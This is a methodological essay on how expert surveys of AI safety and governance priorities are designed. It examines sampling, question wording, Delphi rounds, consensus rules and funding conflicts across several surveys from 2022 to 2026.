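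This split shows how much an average can depend on who is invited. The summary gives no average for either group, but suppose the first averaged +0.3 and the second −0.6. With equal numbers in each, the overall average would be −0.15, close to the real one. If the first group had made up 70% of the respondents, it would have been +0.03. Inviting a few different people could have turned a slight preference for less work into a slight preference for more.

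Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields, out of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered, or about nine of them. Some of the other 49 may have considered technical research essential but chosen other sub-fields because they thought it was already well funded.

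The enthusiasm for advocacy that surprised Aird in 2022 had apparently become the leading view by 2026. This change could come from new opinions or from new respondents, because the two surveys used different lists of people, and the second list was of people a conference organiser wanted to bring together. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without asking some of the same people twice.

### The dispute over who was invited

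One critic, commenting on the published results, called the process an echo chamber. The critic argued that the organisers had picked attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas common in effective altruism and at two of the shared offices where its members work, and that these attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The reading list included several widely read memos in which prominent members of that group recommended more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. According to the critic, the organisers then polled the attendees and presented the result as what leaders in the field believed.

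An organiser partly agreed. It was fair to point out some selection, since the event was about existential risk, and some people had answered the survey after reading the memos and the agenda. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at first, and soon let attendees' votes decide which were shown most prominently. Memos on the dangers of AI that does what its owners want were popular in those votes, while some of the recommended memos did less well. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that many had considered the questions long before the event. The organiser admitted not having the full data.

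The votes are weak evidence against the criticism, because a group chosen for its shared ideas would also vote for memos that express them. The timing of the answers matters more. If the organisers recorded when each answer came in, they could compare ratings from before and after the memos went out. Similar support for work on human takeover before and after would suggest that the memos had little effect, though it would not show that the guest list was balanced.

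Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point, since several schools of thought also care about existential risk and do not belong to the group the critic had described. The commenter listed five:

- people close to MIRI
- supporters of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
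- people close to Anthropic, who tend to be more positive about racing to build AI

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

The same commenter was more worried about who represented each school. Each one has only a few leaders, and a meeting as large as the summit mixes their answers with those of many less influential people. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the handful of people in each school who most strongly reject the majority view, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that test. Adding people from every school would address the first critic's complaint, but this one would call for limiting the list to thought leaders, which shortens it and gives each invitation more influence on the result. An author has to decide whether the survey is meant to describe a whole community or its most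 influential members.

A third commenter noted that people who worry about AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated work.

The first critic also offered a different explanation for the −0.14, but called it a wild guess. Some respondents may have taken "on the current margin" to mean that the whole field could grow, and asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another, so something has to get a negative score. One respondent's comment supports the general point that people read the question differently. That person thought all the areas deserved much more support and had therefore used a third reading, rating them mainly by how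 neglected they were. The organiser's reply did not address this criticism.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the headline result without mentioning these doubts. It argues that an extra unit of effort does more good through advocacy than through research, and describes the summit as a survey of "AI safety leaders" who put advocacy, policy and governance first. The argument may be right, and it has other support. For example, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. But the survey supports it less than the label "AI safety leaders" suggests, because people chosen through one network cannot show what such leaders in general believe.

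### Checking an invitation list

Anyone reading a survey of specialists can put a few questions to its invitation list before looking at the ratings.

- Could a stranger rebuild the list from the published rule? "Everyone who published at these conferences" passes, while "people we thought were knowledgeable" and "people we invited to our summit" don't.
- Who would be most annoyed by the main result, and did the authors invite them? If the most obvious opponents are missing, a high average may only show that they weren't asked.
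- Does the list include people who have tried to do the things it asks about? For a goal such as changing liability law, five lawyers may be worth more than fifty generalists.
- What had the invitees recently read or discussed together? A shared reading list can make separate answers less independent than they look.
- Does the result survive without the largest employer or school of thought? If removing one group changes a goal's average from positive to negative, the authors should report that group separately.

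## Choosing the goals and wording the questions

If the questions let specialists approve of everything, their answers may not help a funder choose, even if the specialists are well chosen. This happened in GovAI's 2023 survey, which has influenced several later ones.

### A survey in which everything won

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do to reduce risk. The questionnaire had 50 statements, most beginning "AGI labs should". Respondents rated each one from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), or said that they didn't know. Half of them finished within 11 minutes.

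All 50 statements had a positive average. The overall mean was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Five practices averaged 1.8 or 1.9: assessing a model's risks before deployment, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people can use it, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make it misbehave. The least popular idea, that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, averaged 0.4.

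GovAI reported "overwhelming support" for many of the practices. This helped anyone drafting a safety standard, who needs to know which rules experts will resist, but it was much less helpful to a funder who could afford to promote only three of the 50 practices. Most respondents strongly agreed with 28 of them, and strongly agreeing with two practices doesn't show which one a respondent thinks matters more. Two respondents could have given identical answers even if one wanted to spend nine-tenths of a budget on audits and the other wanted to spend nine-tenths on red teaming.

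Approval of a practice also doesn't fall when the practice no longer needs promoting. According to the paper, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already used red teaming in 2023. A respondent could strongly agree that companies should do it and see no reason to spend more money promoting it. Low scores are hard to interpret too. Respondents may have thought that notifying competitors was undesirable, or only that companies would never do it. It's unclear which, because respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

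The researchers suspected that respondents would have agreed less with their abstract statements if each had specified exactly how to carry out the practice. They considered the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could build detailed rules on it. But it was almost impossible to reject the statements that companies should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who thinks today's models are harmless and someone who wants to halt all training tomorrow can both agree with the statement about pausing, because each decides what is sufficiently dangerous.

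### What two evaluators made of it

The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. It also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

The evaluator in the Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) called the paper insightful but worried that safety-minded people were over-represented. The evaluator also doubted that agreement in the abstract shows what people would support in practice. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* quotes a passage questioning whether respondents would still favour red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases.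 The survey can't show this, since none of its statements mentioned a delay.

Another criticism was that some statements came from what AI companies already did or planned to do, so company staff may have been endorsing their own employers' practices. The evaluator wanted a stated rule for including or excluding a practice. Company staff did agree more with the statements, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, but this could also be because they knew more about which practices work. No single statement showed a significant difference between the groups, though with 25 people from companies and 13 in each of the other two groups, the survey could easily have missed one.

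An evaluator also questioned the paper's conclusion that its findings suggest AI companies need to improve their risk management, writing that one could agree with it and still not see how it follows from the results. The objection is sound, because respondents were asked only what companies should do, not what they were failing to do. The evidence that companies were falling short came from the authors' own search of public information, in which they found no sign that the companies had structures such as a board risk committee.

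### Asking what would work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about effectiveness instead of approval. They contacted 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. The survey covered 27 measures that AI companies could take. Respondents said how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination.

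Separate ratings for each risk show whether respondents expect a measure to help with every risk or only some. Between 66% and 75% of respondents thought that protecting whistleblowers would be effective, depending on the risk. For filtering dangerous requests and outputs, the share ranged from 51% to 84%. A single question about effectiveness would have hidden this difference. A survey on intermediate goals could likewise have respondents rate each goal under each theory of victory, which the 2022 survey did not do.

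Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. The answers can therefore rank measures by what they might achieve at their best, but not by what they would probably achieve, because measures that are easy to get wrong received the same assumption of success as simple ones. Several respondents complained that effectiveness depended on these very large "ifs". Uuk and colleagues also left out most costs, and warned that someone who thinks a measure would work may not want it adopted.

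Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible" if the science behind it was too immature. No more than 9% did so for any measure, and Uuk and colleagues concluded that at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. But this assumes that everyone who didn't choose the option believed the measure was feasible. Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and some doubted, for example, that anyone could predict a model's risks before training it. The option also didn't cover political resistance or expense, so it can help identify immature techniques but can't show which measures would be hardest to introduce.

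The most useful question for setting priorities asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best in combination. Almost two-thirds included outside audits before a model's release. Because each expert chose ten of 27 measures, the average measure must appear on 37% of the lists (10 ÷ 27), whatever the respondents think. Two-thirds is well above that average. But the paper also supports its eight recommended measures by noting that more than 40% of respondents chose each one, and 40% is only slightly above average. The question also gives a respondent's first and tenth choices equal weight.

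Some measures fared differently in the combinations than on their own. Banning high-stakes uses of AI moved up, while giving approved researchers access to models moved down. A measure may lose value when others in the package already do its job, and rating measures one at a time can't reveal this. Uuk and colleagues cautioned that the differences might also just reflect inconsistent answers in a long survey.

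### Separating importance from tractability

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked questions closer to a funder's. They covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 of the 515 researchers they invited responded. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about an area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

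Rating importance and tractability separately lets a funder see why an area scored badly. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A single rating might have put this area in the middle of the list, making it look as if respondents thought it mattered little. The separate scores suggest that it matters a great deal but needs more money or time. The survey report recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for such work.

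The ranking depends partly on the sum, the deadline and the threshold for severe harm. An area that needs $50 million and five years will look intractable however good the investment would be, so these tractability scores are a poor guide for a large foundation. An area that would prevent accidents killing a few hundred people could get the same full marks for importance as one that would prevent human extinction, so the survey can't rank areas by how much they reduce existential risk.

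How strongly respondents agree is also a poor measure of how large a reduction in risk they expect. Someone certain that a project would cut the risk by 10% might strongly agree that the reduction is significant. Someone who thinks the project has a 50% chance of halving the risk might choose "neutral", although the expected reduction is 2.5 times as large. The effectiveness ratings in Uuk and colleagues' survey have the same weakness.

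O'Brien and colleagues produced a single ranking by multiplying each area's average importance by its average tractability. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. But the product depends on how the answers are numbered. If they were numbered from zero ("strongly disagree") instead of one, the same responses would move research into how language models reason from 12th to 14th among the 15 leading areas. Publishing both averages, as they did, lets readers combine them differently.

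Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and rated only areas within them. This spared them from judging subjects they didn't know, but as a result different people rated different areas, and each area got only about five assessments. Specialists may also think more highly of their own subject than outsiders would, which couldn't be checked because the answers were anonymous. Having everyone also rate the same few areas would partly address this by showing whether some groups give higher marks in general.

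### Putting rival answers on the list

A threshold for AI is a point set in advance beyond which a company must take extra precautions. One example is a limit on the amount of computing used to train a model. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to say how much they agreed with 98 statements about such thresholds, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

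They used the same scale as the GovAI survey, but several statements had clearly negative averages, largely because some statements gave competing answers to the same question. Respondents didn't have to choose only one answer, but it was hard to agree with all of them. On who should set thresholds, for example, respondents rejected AI companies alone (−1.43) and governments alone (−0.42), were neutral about the two together (−0.03), and supported panels that also included academics, civil society and people affected by AI (+1.08).

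Rival statements can rank options only within a question. Respondents agreed even more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56), but this doesn't mean verification is a higher priority than deciding who sets them. The survey also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, or for which problems. Some participants raised doubts about this, and the authors accepted that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Surveys need to give respondents a way to say that a whole approach is a waste of money.

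### Building the list

Most authors start from published proposals and then ask colleagues what is missing. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the literature, had 15 people at a conference rate an early list of 37 measures, and used their advice to cut it to 27. O'Brien and colleagues adapted an existing overview of technical problems, consulted about 15 experts and tested the questionnaire on a small group. They also published their rules for inclusion, which required an area to be technical and to concern AI models or their immediate surroundings. Readers therefore know that policy research is absent because these rules excluded it, and that the ranking does not measure its value.

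How finely a survey divides its list can also affect the results. GovAI had separate statements on a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Uuk and colleagues combined all three with other items into one measure, so someone who liked only the audit team had to accept or reject the whole bundle. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, six of the ten leading areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, partly because the list had separate entries for weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A single entry for "dangerous capability evaluations" could have taken only one place in the top ten, even if respondents supported it just as strongly.

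Readers should also ask whether anyone who wrote the list stands to gain from it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors worked for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings, and standards for top-tier red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. This doesn't prove bias, since outside experts supplied the scores. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors worked, had independent reviewers check whether the method could have favoured the company.

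Open questions can reveal what a list has missed. GovAI asked for missing practices at the end of its survey, and respondents suggested 50 more, as many as were on the original list. Only two of these came from more than one person, and some were variations on statements the respondents had just read. An open question before the list shows what people think of without prompting. The 2022 survey included open questions both before and after the list. If there is room for only one, an early question is better for learning what specialists consider most important, and a late one is better for improving the next list.

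### Words that respondents read differently

Vague wording makes experts seem to agree more than they do, and it can also make them seem more unsure than they are. In GovAI's survey, a quarter of respondents said they didn't know whether companies should adopt enterprise risk management, a system for managing risks across a whole organisation. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues thought many hadn't known the term, and said they should have explained it more accessibly. The statement averaged 1.0, while a similarly phrased one about information security standards averaged 1.5.

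The "I don't know" option kept that confusion out of the average. If those 13 people had instead chosen the midpoint, the score would have dropped from 1.0 to about 0.75, and unfamiliarity would have looked like weak support. Authors should report the number of "I don't know" answers separately, so they can see which items to explain better or investigate further.

Leaving out the actor has a similar effect. GovAI's respondents were relatively unenthusiastic about registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" (1.1). The researchers had deliberately not named the actor, and guessed that respondents were unsure who would be suitable. An American might have imagined the Commerce Department, and a European the EU's AI Office. The survey also gave no dates, so some respondents may have had the next year or two in mind, and others the time when AGI is close.

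Respondents can interpret even ordinary words differently. Schuett, Choi and colleagues found strong support for "future-proof" thresholds (+1.47), but the term could mean thresholds that survive changes in technology or, nearly the opposite, thresholds that someone updates frequently. Testing the questionnaire on a few people, and having them explain each item in their own words, would catch many such problems before the full survey.

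But precision makes a questionnaire longer, and people give up on long ones. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, 29 respondents started but didn't finish. In the thresholds survey, each statement in the opening question received about 160 answers, and each statement in the last question about 113. It may therefore be more useful to ask about 20 clear goals than 100 vague ones.

### Making respondents face a trade-off

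Gekker and colleagues show that rankings can change substantially when they account for effort. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored priorities for protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks. Seven other experts judged how difficult each one would be. Gekker and colleagues used these scores to list the top ten priorities for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which took account of effort and how much others were already doing. Only two priorities, sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents, appeared on both lists.

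A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, and an online collection of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the top ten on the other list. The importance ranking suits a government deciding what it must eventually achieve, while someone with a small budget may prefer the cost-effectiveness ranking. However, dividing benefits by effort favours small tasks, such as agreeing on standard terminology, which made the cost-effectiveness top ten.

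Ranking questions are another way to force a choice, but experts may resist them. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round 2024 survey of 29 European AI experts. In the first round, respondents found some ranking questions difficult and considered many options equally important, so the researchers dropped the format in the second. Asking respondents to rate the same statement separately for desirability and likelihood worked better. In the first round, 86% thought it desirable to have robust global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Asking both questions stops people from expressing a hope when researchers want a forecast, as the 2022 respondents may have done when they rated preventing wars between great powers.

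When respondents divide a fixed budget, they can rate goals equally, but giving more to one goal leaves less for the others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents standing in for members of the public must give each priority a percentage, and the percentages must add up to 100. Specialists could divide an imaginary $100 million in the same way. Splitting it among 53 goals would be tedious, so they might first choose ten to fund. Survey designers would have to specify what others are already spending, to avoid the confusion over "the current margin" in the 2026 summit survey. Even then, respondents might give a goal a large share because it is expensive, not because an extra dollar would do the most good there.

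There is still demand for a survey that compares methods directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking AI experts in the United States and China which methods are most promising for each risk. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present. A survey that only asked whether experts approve of each method would hide most of those contradictions and so lose much of its purpose.

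### Rewriting a vague goal

Suppose a draft survey includes the statement "AI companies should undergo appropriate independent audits." Outside audits scored 1.8 in GovAI's survey and were the favourite in Uuk and colleagues' combinations, so another question about approval would add little. The authors could replace it with this item, in which the project and its figures are invented:

> From 2027 to 2029, a foundation would spend $10 million a year on two non-profit teams that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The teams would ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for four weeks' access to each new flagship model before its release. This would delay each release by about a month.
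>
> a. How likely is it that at least two of the three companies would agree by the end of 2029? (0–100%, or "I don't know")
>
> b. If they did, how would this change the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2050? (Increase it; no real change; reduce it by up to 1% of its present level; by 1–5%; by more than 5%; "I don't know")
>
> c. This survey describes ten projects, each costing $30 million. Which three, if any, would you fund?
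>
> d. What is the main reason for your answers about this project?

Each change deals with a problem in the original:

- "Appropriate" has gone, and the description says who would test what, and for how long. Respondents can no longer each imagine their favourite kind of audit.
- The item names the funder's budget, the companies and the dates, so respondents judge a project that someone could actually pay for.
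- It mentions the delay, which lets people who support audits only when they cost companies nothing show it.
- Questions a and b separate feasibility from value. A respondent may think that audits would help a lot but that the companies would refuse them, and the funder would then know to work on persuading the companies.
- Question b asks about the size of the effect on existential risk, and allows for harm.
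- Question c makes the project compete with nine others. If respondents all fund three and choose at random, each project will get 30% of them, so the authors know what an unremarkable result looks like.
- The last question helps to explain low scores, which GovAI's authors could only guess at.

The new item is also narrower. Someone who strongly favours audits might reject this project because they want government inspectors to do the testing, and the survey would need a second item to detect that.

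## Running the survey in one round or several, and publishing it

Even a carefully worded question can produce answers that the researchers can't explain. Suppose one specialist gives the invented audit project a 90% chance of winning the AI companies' cooperation and another gives it 10%. The first may know of a promise that the second hasn't heard about, or the second may have spent a year negotiating with the companies' lawyers. If the survey has only one round, neither learns what the other knows, and the researchers publish an average of 50%, which neither specialist believes.

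In a Delphi study, both would have a chance to revise their ratings. Respondents first rate the items alone and write down their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names. Respondents keep or revise their ratings, and the organisers may repeat the process. If the specialist who said 10% reads about the promise and moves to 60%, the two ratings are closer because both respondents now know a fact that only one of them knew before.

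A second round would have suited parts of the 2022 survey. If a vague description had left respondents unsure, the authors could have rewritten it and asked again. They could also have shown a goal's supporters why some of their colleagues were worried about it. But once respondents have seen one another's answers, their later answers are no longer independent, so anyone running a Delphi study should publish the first-round ratings as well as the final ones.

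### Talking before the second estimate

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers have used mainly in ecology and biosecurity, adds a group discussion. Each participant first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's figures and discusses them with a facilitator, in person or online, without having to reach agreement. Afterwards each participant privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

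The discussion lets people ask one another what they meant, which is hard to do in written comments. In the Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated who was responsible for addressing risks to "AI welfare". Some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. Three rounds of written feedback did not clear this up, though a facilitator might have spotted the confusion in the first few minutes of a discussion. The researchers left the topic out of their main charts.

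In a discussion, participants may recognise a senior colleague's opinion and defer to it, and a group of a hundred is too large for a useful discussion. A survey of intermediate goals could use an ordinary questionnaire for the full list and hold a discussion only on the few goals that participants disagree about most.

### Three rounds in the autumn of 2025

The Delphi study's core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached people through professional networks and let anyone apply through a public form. Applicants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The largest group came from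 universities, and only nine participants said they worked at frontier AI companies.

The team could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey, compared with 47% in 2022. The response rate for the rest of the panel can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the public form or heard about the study through a network. The researchers acknowledged that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

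In September, each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. In October, the experts saw charts of the first-round answers and the written comments, and could change their ratings. They did the same in November with the second-round results. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

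The supplementary material gives examples of the feedback. For the risk that AI pursues its own goals, the page opened with an AI-written summary of 12 comments, which experts could expand to read in full. According to the summary, "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic precautions would be enough. But 125 members of the panel had declared expertise on that risk, so a reader could easily have mistaken the views of a few commenters for those of the whole group. Organisers who summarise comments should say how many people wrote them.

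In the examples, respondents received feedback on vulnerability ratings in the second and third rounds, but on severity only in the third. If the whole study worked this way, respondents revised the severity figures, which include the much-quoted chances of catastrophe, once after feedback instead of twice.

### Telling agreement from conformity

The main text of the Delphi paper doesn't report how far ratings moved between rounds, so a reader can't tell how much of the final agreement existed at the start. The team has put its data online, which may let someone else work it out.

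Changes in ratings between rounds are hard to interpret. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous name, but a chart of the panel's ratings still shows them where the majority is. Someone who moves towards the middle may have read a good argument or may dislike being in the minority. Organisers can ask everyone who changes a rating which comment persuaded them. A stronger test would be to show half the panel only the chart and the other half only the reasons. If the half that saw only the chart converged just as much, the arguments probably had little effect. Following a well-informed majority can be sensible, but it adds no evidence that the majority is right.

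Unchanged ratings are also ambiguous. The Delphi team pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, which made it easiest to leave them as they were. An expert who did so may have considered the objections and rejected them, or may have just clicked past the page.

When respondents drop out of a multi-round survey, agreement can increase without anyone changing their mind. Suppose eight respondents rate a goal +2 and two rate it −2. The average is +1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. If the feedback discourages the two opponents and they quit, the average rises to +2 and the standard deviation falls to zero. In the 2026 study, 58 people didn't finish, and the main text doesn't compare their first answers with those of people who stayed.

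The definition of consensus also matters. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the Delphi team required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale. More than a set share of respondents also had to choose the median itself, but this share is 60% in the methods section and 50% in the supplement. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

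Part of that contrast may come from the rule. When the median is the top answer, at least half the respondents must have chosen it, which already satisfies most of the second requirement. A median in the middle doesn't require that much agreement. If answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the median is 3, but only a fifth of respondents chose it. Organisers should choose one rule before they see any answers, and check how it works at each point of the scale.

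The study did not push all the experts towards one view. Each could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three at random.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Experts rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, an expert could put 60 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic", which conveys more than a single score would.

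The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. The researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophic harm at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore fit neither category.

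The top category also ranges from a $100 billion loss to an "existential threat to humanity". An expert who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking almost entirely of financial losses. The figures therefore can't show how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, or which risks contribute most to it.

If present practice continues, with no new precautions specific to AI, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, according to the panel's average estimates. If governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks, the chance stays above 10% for five of them and is at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the average estimates for power centralisation and for some of the risks where they fell most.

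| Risk | Present practice | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI in conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks above 10% after mitigation were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

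The researchers caution that these numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and nobody has checked this panel's judgements in that way. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that a fifth said 50% and the rest said zero.

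The 10% line has no special meaning either. The researchers used it to compare the risks, and noted that small changes to the severity scale could move some of them across it. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of disaster, because the risks overlap and probably occur together. A biological attack designed with AI, for instance, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The panel did not estimate the combined probability.

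The paper doesn't always heed its own warning. In its discussion, it argues that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cites dam safety guidelines. That comparison treats the panel's beliefs as the same kind of evidence as estimates of how often dams fail. The warning about calibration is in a footnote, and the forum post announcing the results, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, gives the headline numbers without it.

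### What the panel did not judge

A funder can learn from the Delphi study which risks experts fear, but not which mitigations to fund, because the researchers did not ask which ones would work, how feasible they were or what they would cost. They kept the mitigation scenario short because they worried that details, such as a percentage of national income, would steer the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another an international treaty.

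The drop between the table's two columns doesn't measure how easy each risk is to reduce. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell by nearly 10 percentage points, about as much as the figure for competition between developers. But it started higher, so it fell by about 44%, while the figure for competition fell by more than half. The researchers also pointed out that experts may have been thinking of mitigations already under way. If so, part of the drop would happen without a new donor's help.

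They proposed a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. Such a study would be much closer to a survey of intermediate goals, and would have to describe each mitigation in enough detail for everyone to judge the same thing. For disagreements that remain after several rounds, they suggested adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides work together to find out why they disagree.

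### How much to ask of busy people

For each risk in the 2026 questionnaire, an expert could divide 100 points among the severity levels under two scenarios, rate the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and rate the vulnerability of 14 industries, for a total of 30 answers. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, so someone who answered everything would have given roughly 250 answers before revising any. This workload helps explain why the researchers filled in old answers in advance and made first-round comments optional, although both choices weakened the feedback.

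The 2022 survey already took respondents several hours to cover 53 goals. If a three-round version had lost people at the same rate as the Delphi study, about 85 of the 107 respondents would have remained. A less time-consuming design would send back only the ten goals with the widest spread of answers. Respondents could read a few strong arguments on each side, and the researchers would learn whether those arguments changed anyone's mind.

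Running more than one round also lets organisers fix their questions, as the two-round survey of European experts did when it dropped its rankings. Organisers who reword an item should not compare its new ratings with the old ones, because any difference may come from the new wording.

### Names, money and authorship

Specialists may be more candid if nobody can tell which answers are theirs, especially when they are judging their employer's policies or a funder's plans. But readers want to know who took the survey. GovAI compromised by publishing a list of respondents who agreed to be named, without showing who gave which answer.

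The Delphi team offered a larger reward, co-authorship of the paper. Its 188 authors are the core team of five and 183 others, many of whom were on the panel. Credit on a prominent paper may persuade busy people to finish three long questionnaires, and readers can look up the co-authors' jobs. However, many of the people best qualified to review the paper can't assess it independently because their names are on it. Readers may also take the long list as 188 endorsements of the paper's call for regulation, even though the panel rated no policies. MIT Sloan named only the core team as co-authors in its article about the study.

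Anonymity makes it harder for employers to punish an unwelcome answer. According to the paper, collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how much individual interests could influence the results. But a respondent with a commercial interest shifts the average just as much when anonymous as when named, and readers can't detect this. It would help to ask respondents which items they or their employer would profit from, and to report whether the ratings of those who would profit differ from everyone else's.

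Funders have interests too. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it had no influence on the data or the conclusions. Two of the bank's staff were on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Two people among 272 could hardly change an average, but a funder's review of the design deserves more attention because it can affect what everyone is asked. Publishing the funder's comments, and any changes made in response, would let readers judge the funder's influence.

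Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2022 survey, and as Aird recalled the rating question, respondents had to imagine Open Philanthropy paying for work on each goal. A respondent who worked on chip security and hoped for a grant had a reason to rate chip security highly. Others may have hesitated to criticise a possible future funder. Promising that the funder will see only combined results can reduce that hesitation, but it doesn't reduce the incentive for respondents to rate their own field highly.

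### Who gets to see the results

Rethink Priorities did not include the results in its March 2023 post. Readers had to request access to an online folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. When someone asked in the comments why the summary wasn't in the post, another reader answered that the report explained this, but only people with access to the folder could read the report.

Aird wrote in a July 2023 comment that he had approved every request for access, generally within 24 hours. By then he had opened the folder to anyone with the link, because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and because the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people it could be shared with individually. The sharing policy still applied. He did not say in the comment what the risks were. Rethink Priorities' page about the survey has only the original instruction to request access.

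There can be good reasons to restrict a report like this. If specialists say that a funder should try to change the minds of company staff, for example, publishing the plan might make the staff suspicious. But the restrictions also make the findings harder to check. A critic who can see a chart but can't freely reproduce it will struggle to show others where it is wrong. Much of the public discussion has to rely on what Aird remembered in an interview. Meanwhile, the report has influenced newcomers. Aird knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists or in their curricula.

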